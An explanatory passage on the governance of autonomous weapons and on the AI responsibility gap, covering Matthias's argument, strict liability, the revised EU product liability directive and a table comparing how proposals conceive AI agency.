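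Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for over a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of experts. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on elements of a possible instrument and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. A year later the United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution.

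The wording is also in dispute. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is easier to satisfy than meaningful control. As of the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Even if governments agreed on the elements of a treaty, they would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Meanwhile, the general laws of war apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

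### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn would leave some harm with nobody responsible for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can do this fully.
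3. So there will be cases in which neither is responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either.
4. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Suppose a lift's controller learns from its passengers' habits and, after months of good service, leaves a man with a heart condition stuck between floors. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that stopped the lift, and the building's manager couldn't have known about it. If neither was careless, it would seem unfair to blame either.

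One reply is that the manufacturer still controlled whether to sell a lift that goes on learning, and the manager controlled whether to install it. Similarly, someone who keeps a large, unpredictable dog can't foresee each bite, but can foresee that there may be one. This reply is stronger when people knew the machine was risky than when they had good evidence that it was safe.

The other reply is that someone can be legally liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, people must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took all reasonable care. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, and in many places the owners of dangerous animals are liable even if they weren't careless. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes.

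A revised EU directive on product liability makes companies liable for damage caused by defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either the defect or that it caused the damage.

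None of this requires a court to settle whether the lift acts. The same is true of most of the rules and proposals in this section, although they describe AI in quite different ways:

| Rule or proposal | What it takes AI to be | Does it depend on AI being an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | A program that becomes riskier as people give it more control | No. They doubt that AI agents have genuine agency. |
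| Adewumi and colleagues | A system that may come to set its own goals | Yes, for the systems they would ban. |
| Karnofsky | An adviser whose suggestions people carry out | No, but it does depend on people keeping it an adviser. |
| Kolt | An actor with discretion, working for someone else | Only by analogy with human agents. |
| EU AI Act | A product that infers its outputs and can run with some independence | No |
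| Electronic Transactions Act | A tool that can form contracts for its user | No, despite the term "electronic agent". |
| *Moffatt* | Part of a company's website | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A system that should respond to people's moral reasons | No |

Matthias could accept all this and reply that he was asking who is morally responsible, while strict liability only determines who pays. An insurer can compensate the man in the lift without anyone having done wrong. For a stuck lift, that is probably enough. Compensation alone is harder to accept after an autonomous weapon has killed a family, because the survivors may also want someone to blame. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this a retribution gap and warned that people might fill it by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it.

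Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent such cases. It requires that somebody understand the weapon well enough to be responsible before anyone uses it. Under this condition, a commander does wrong by sending out a weapon that nobody understands, even if it hits only soldiers.
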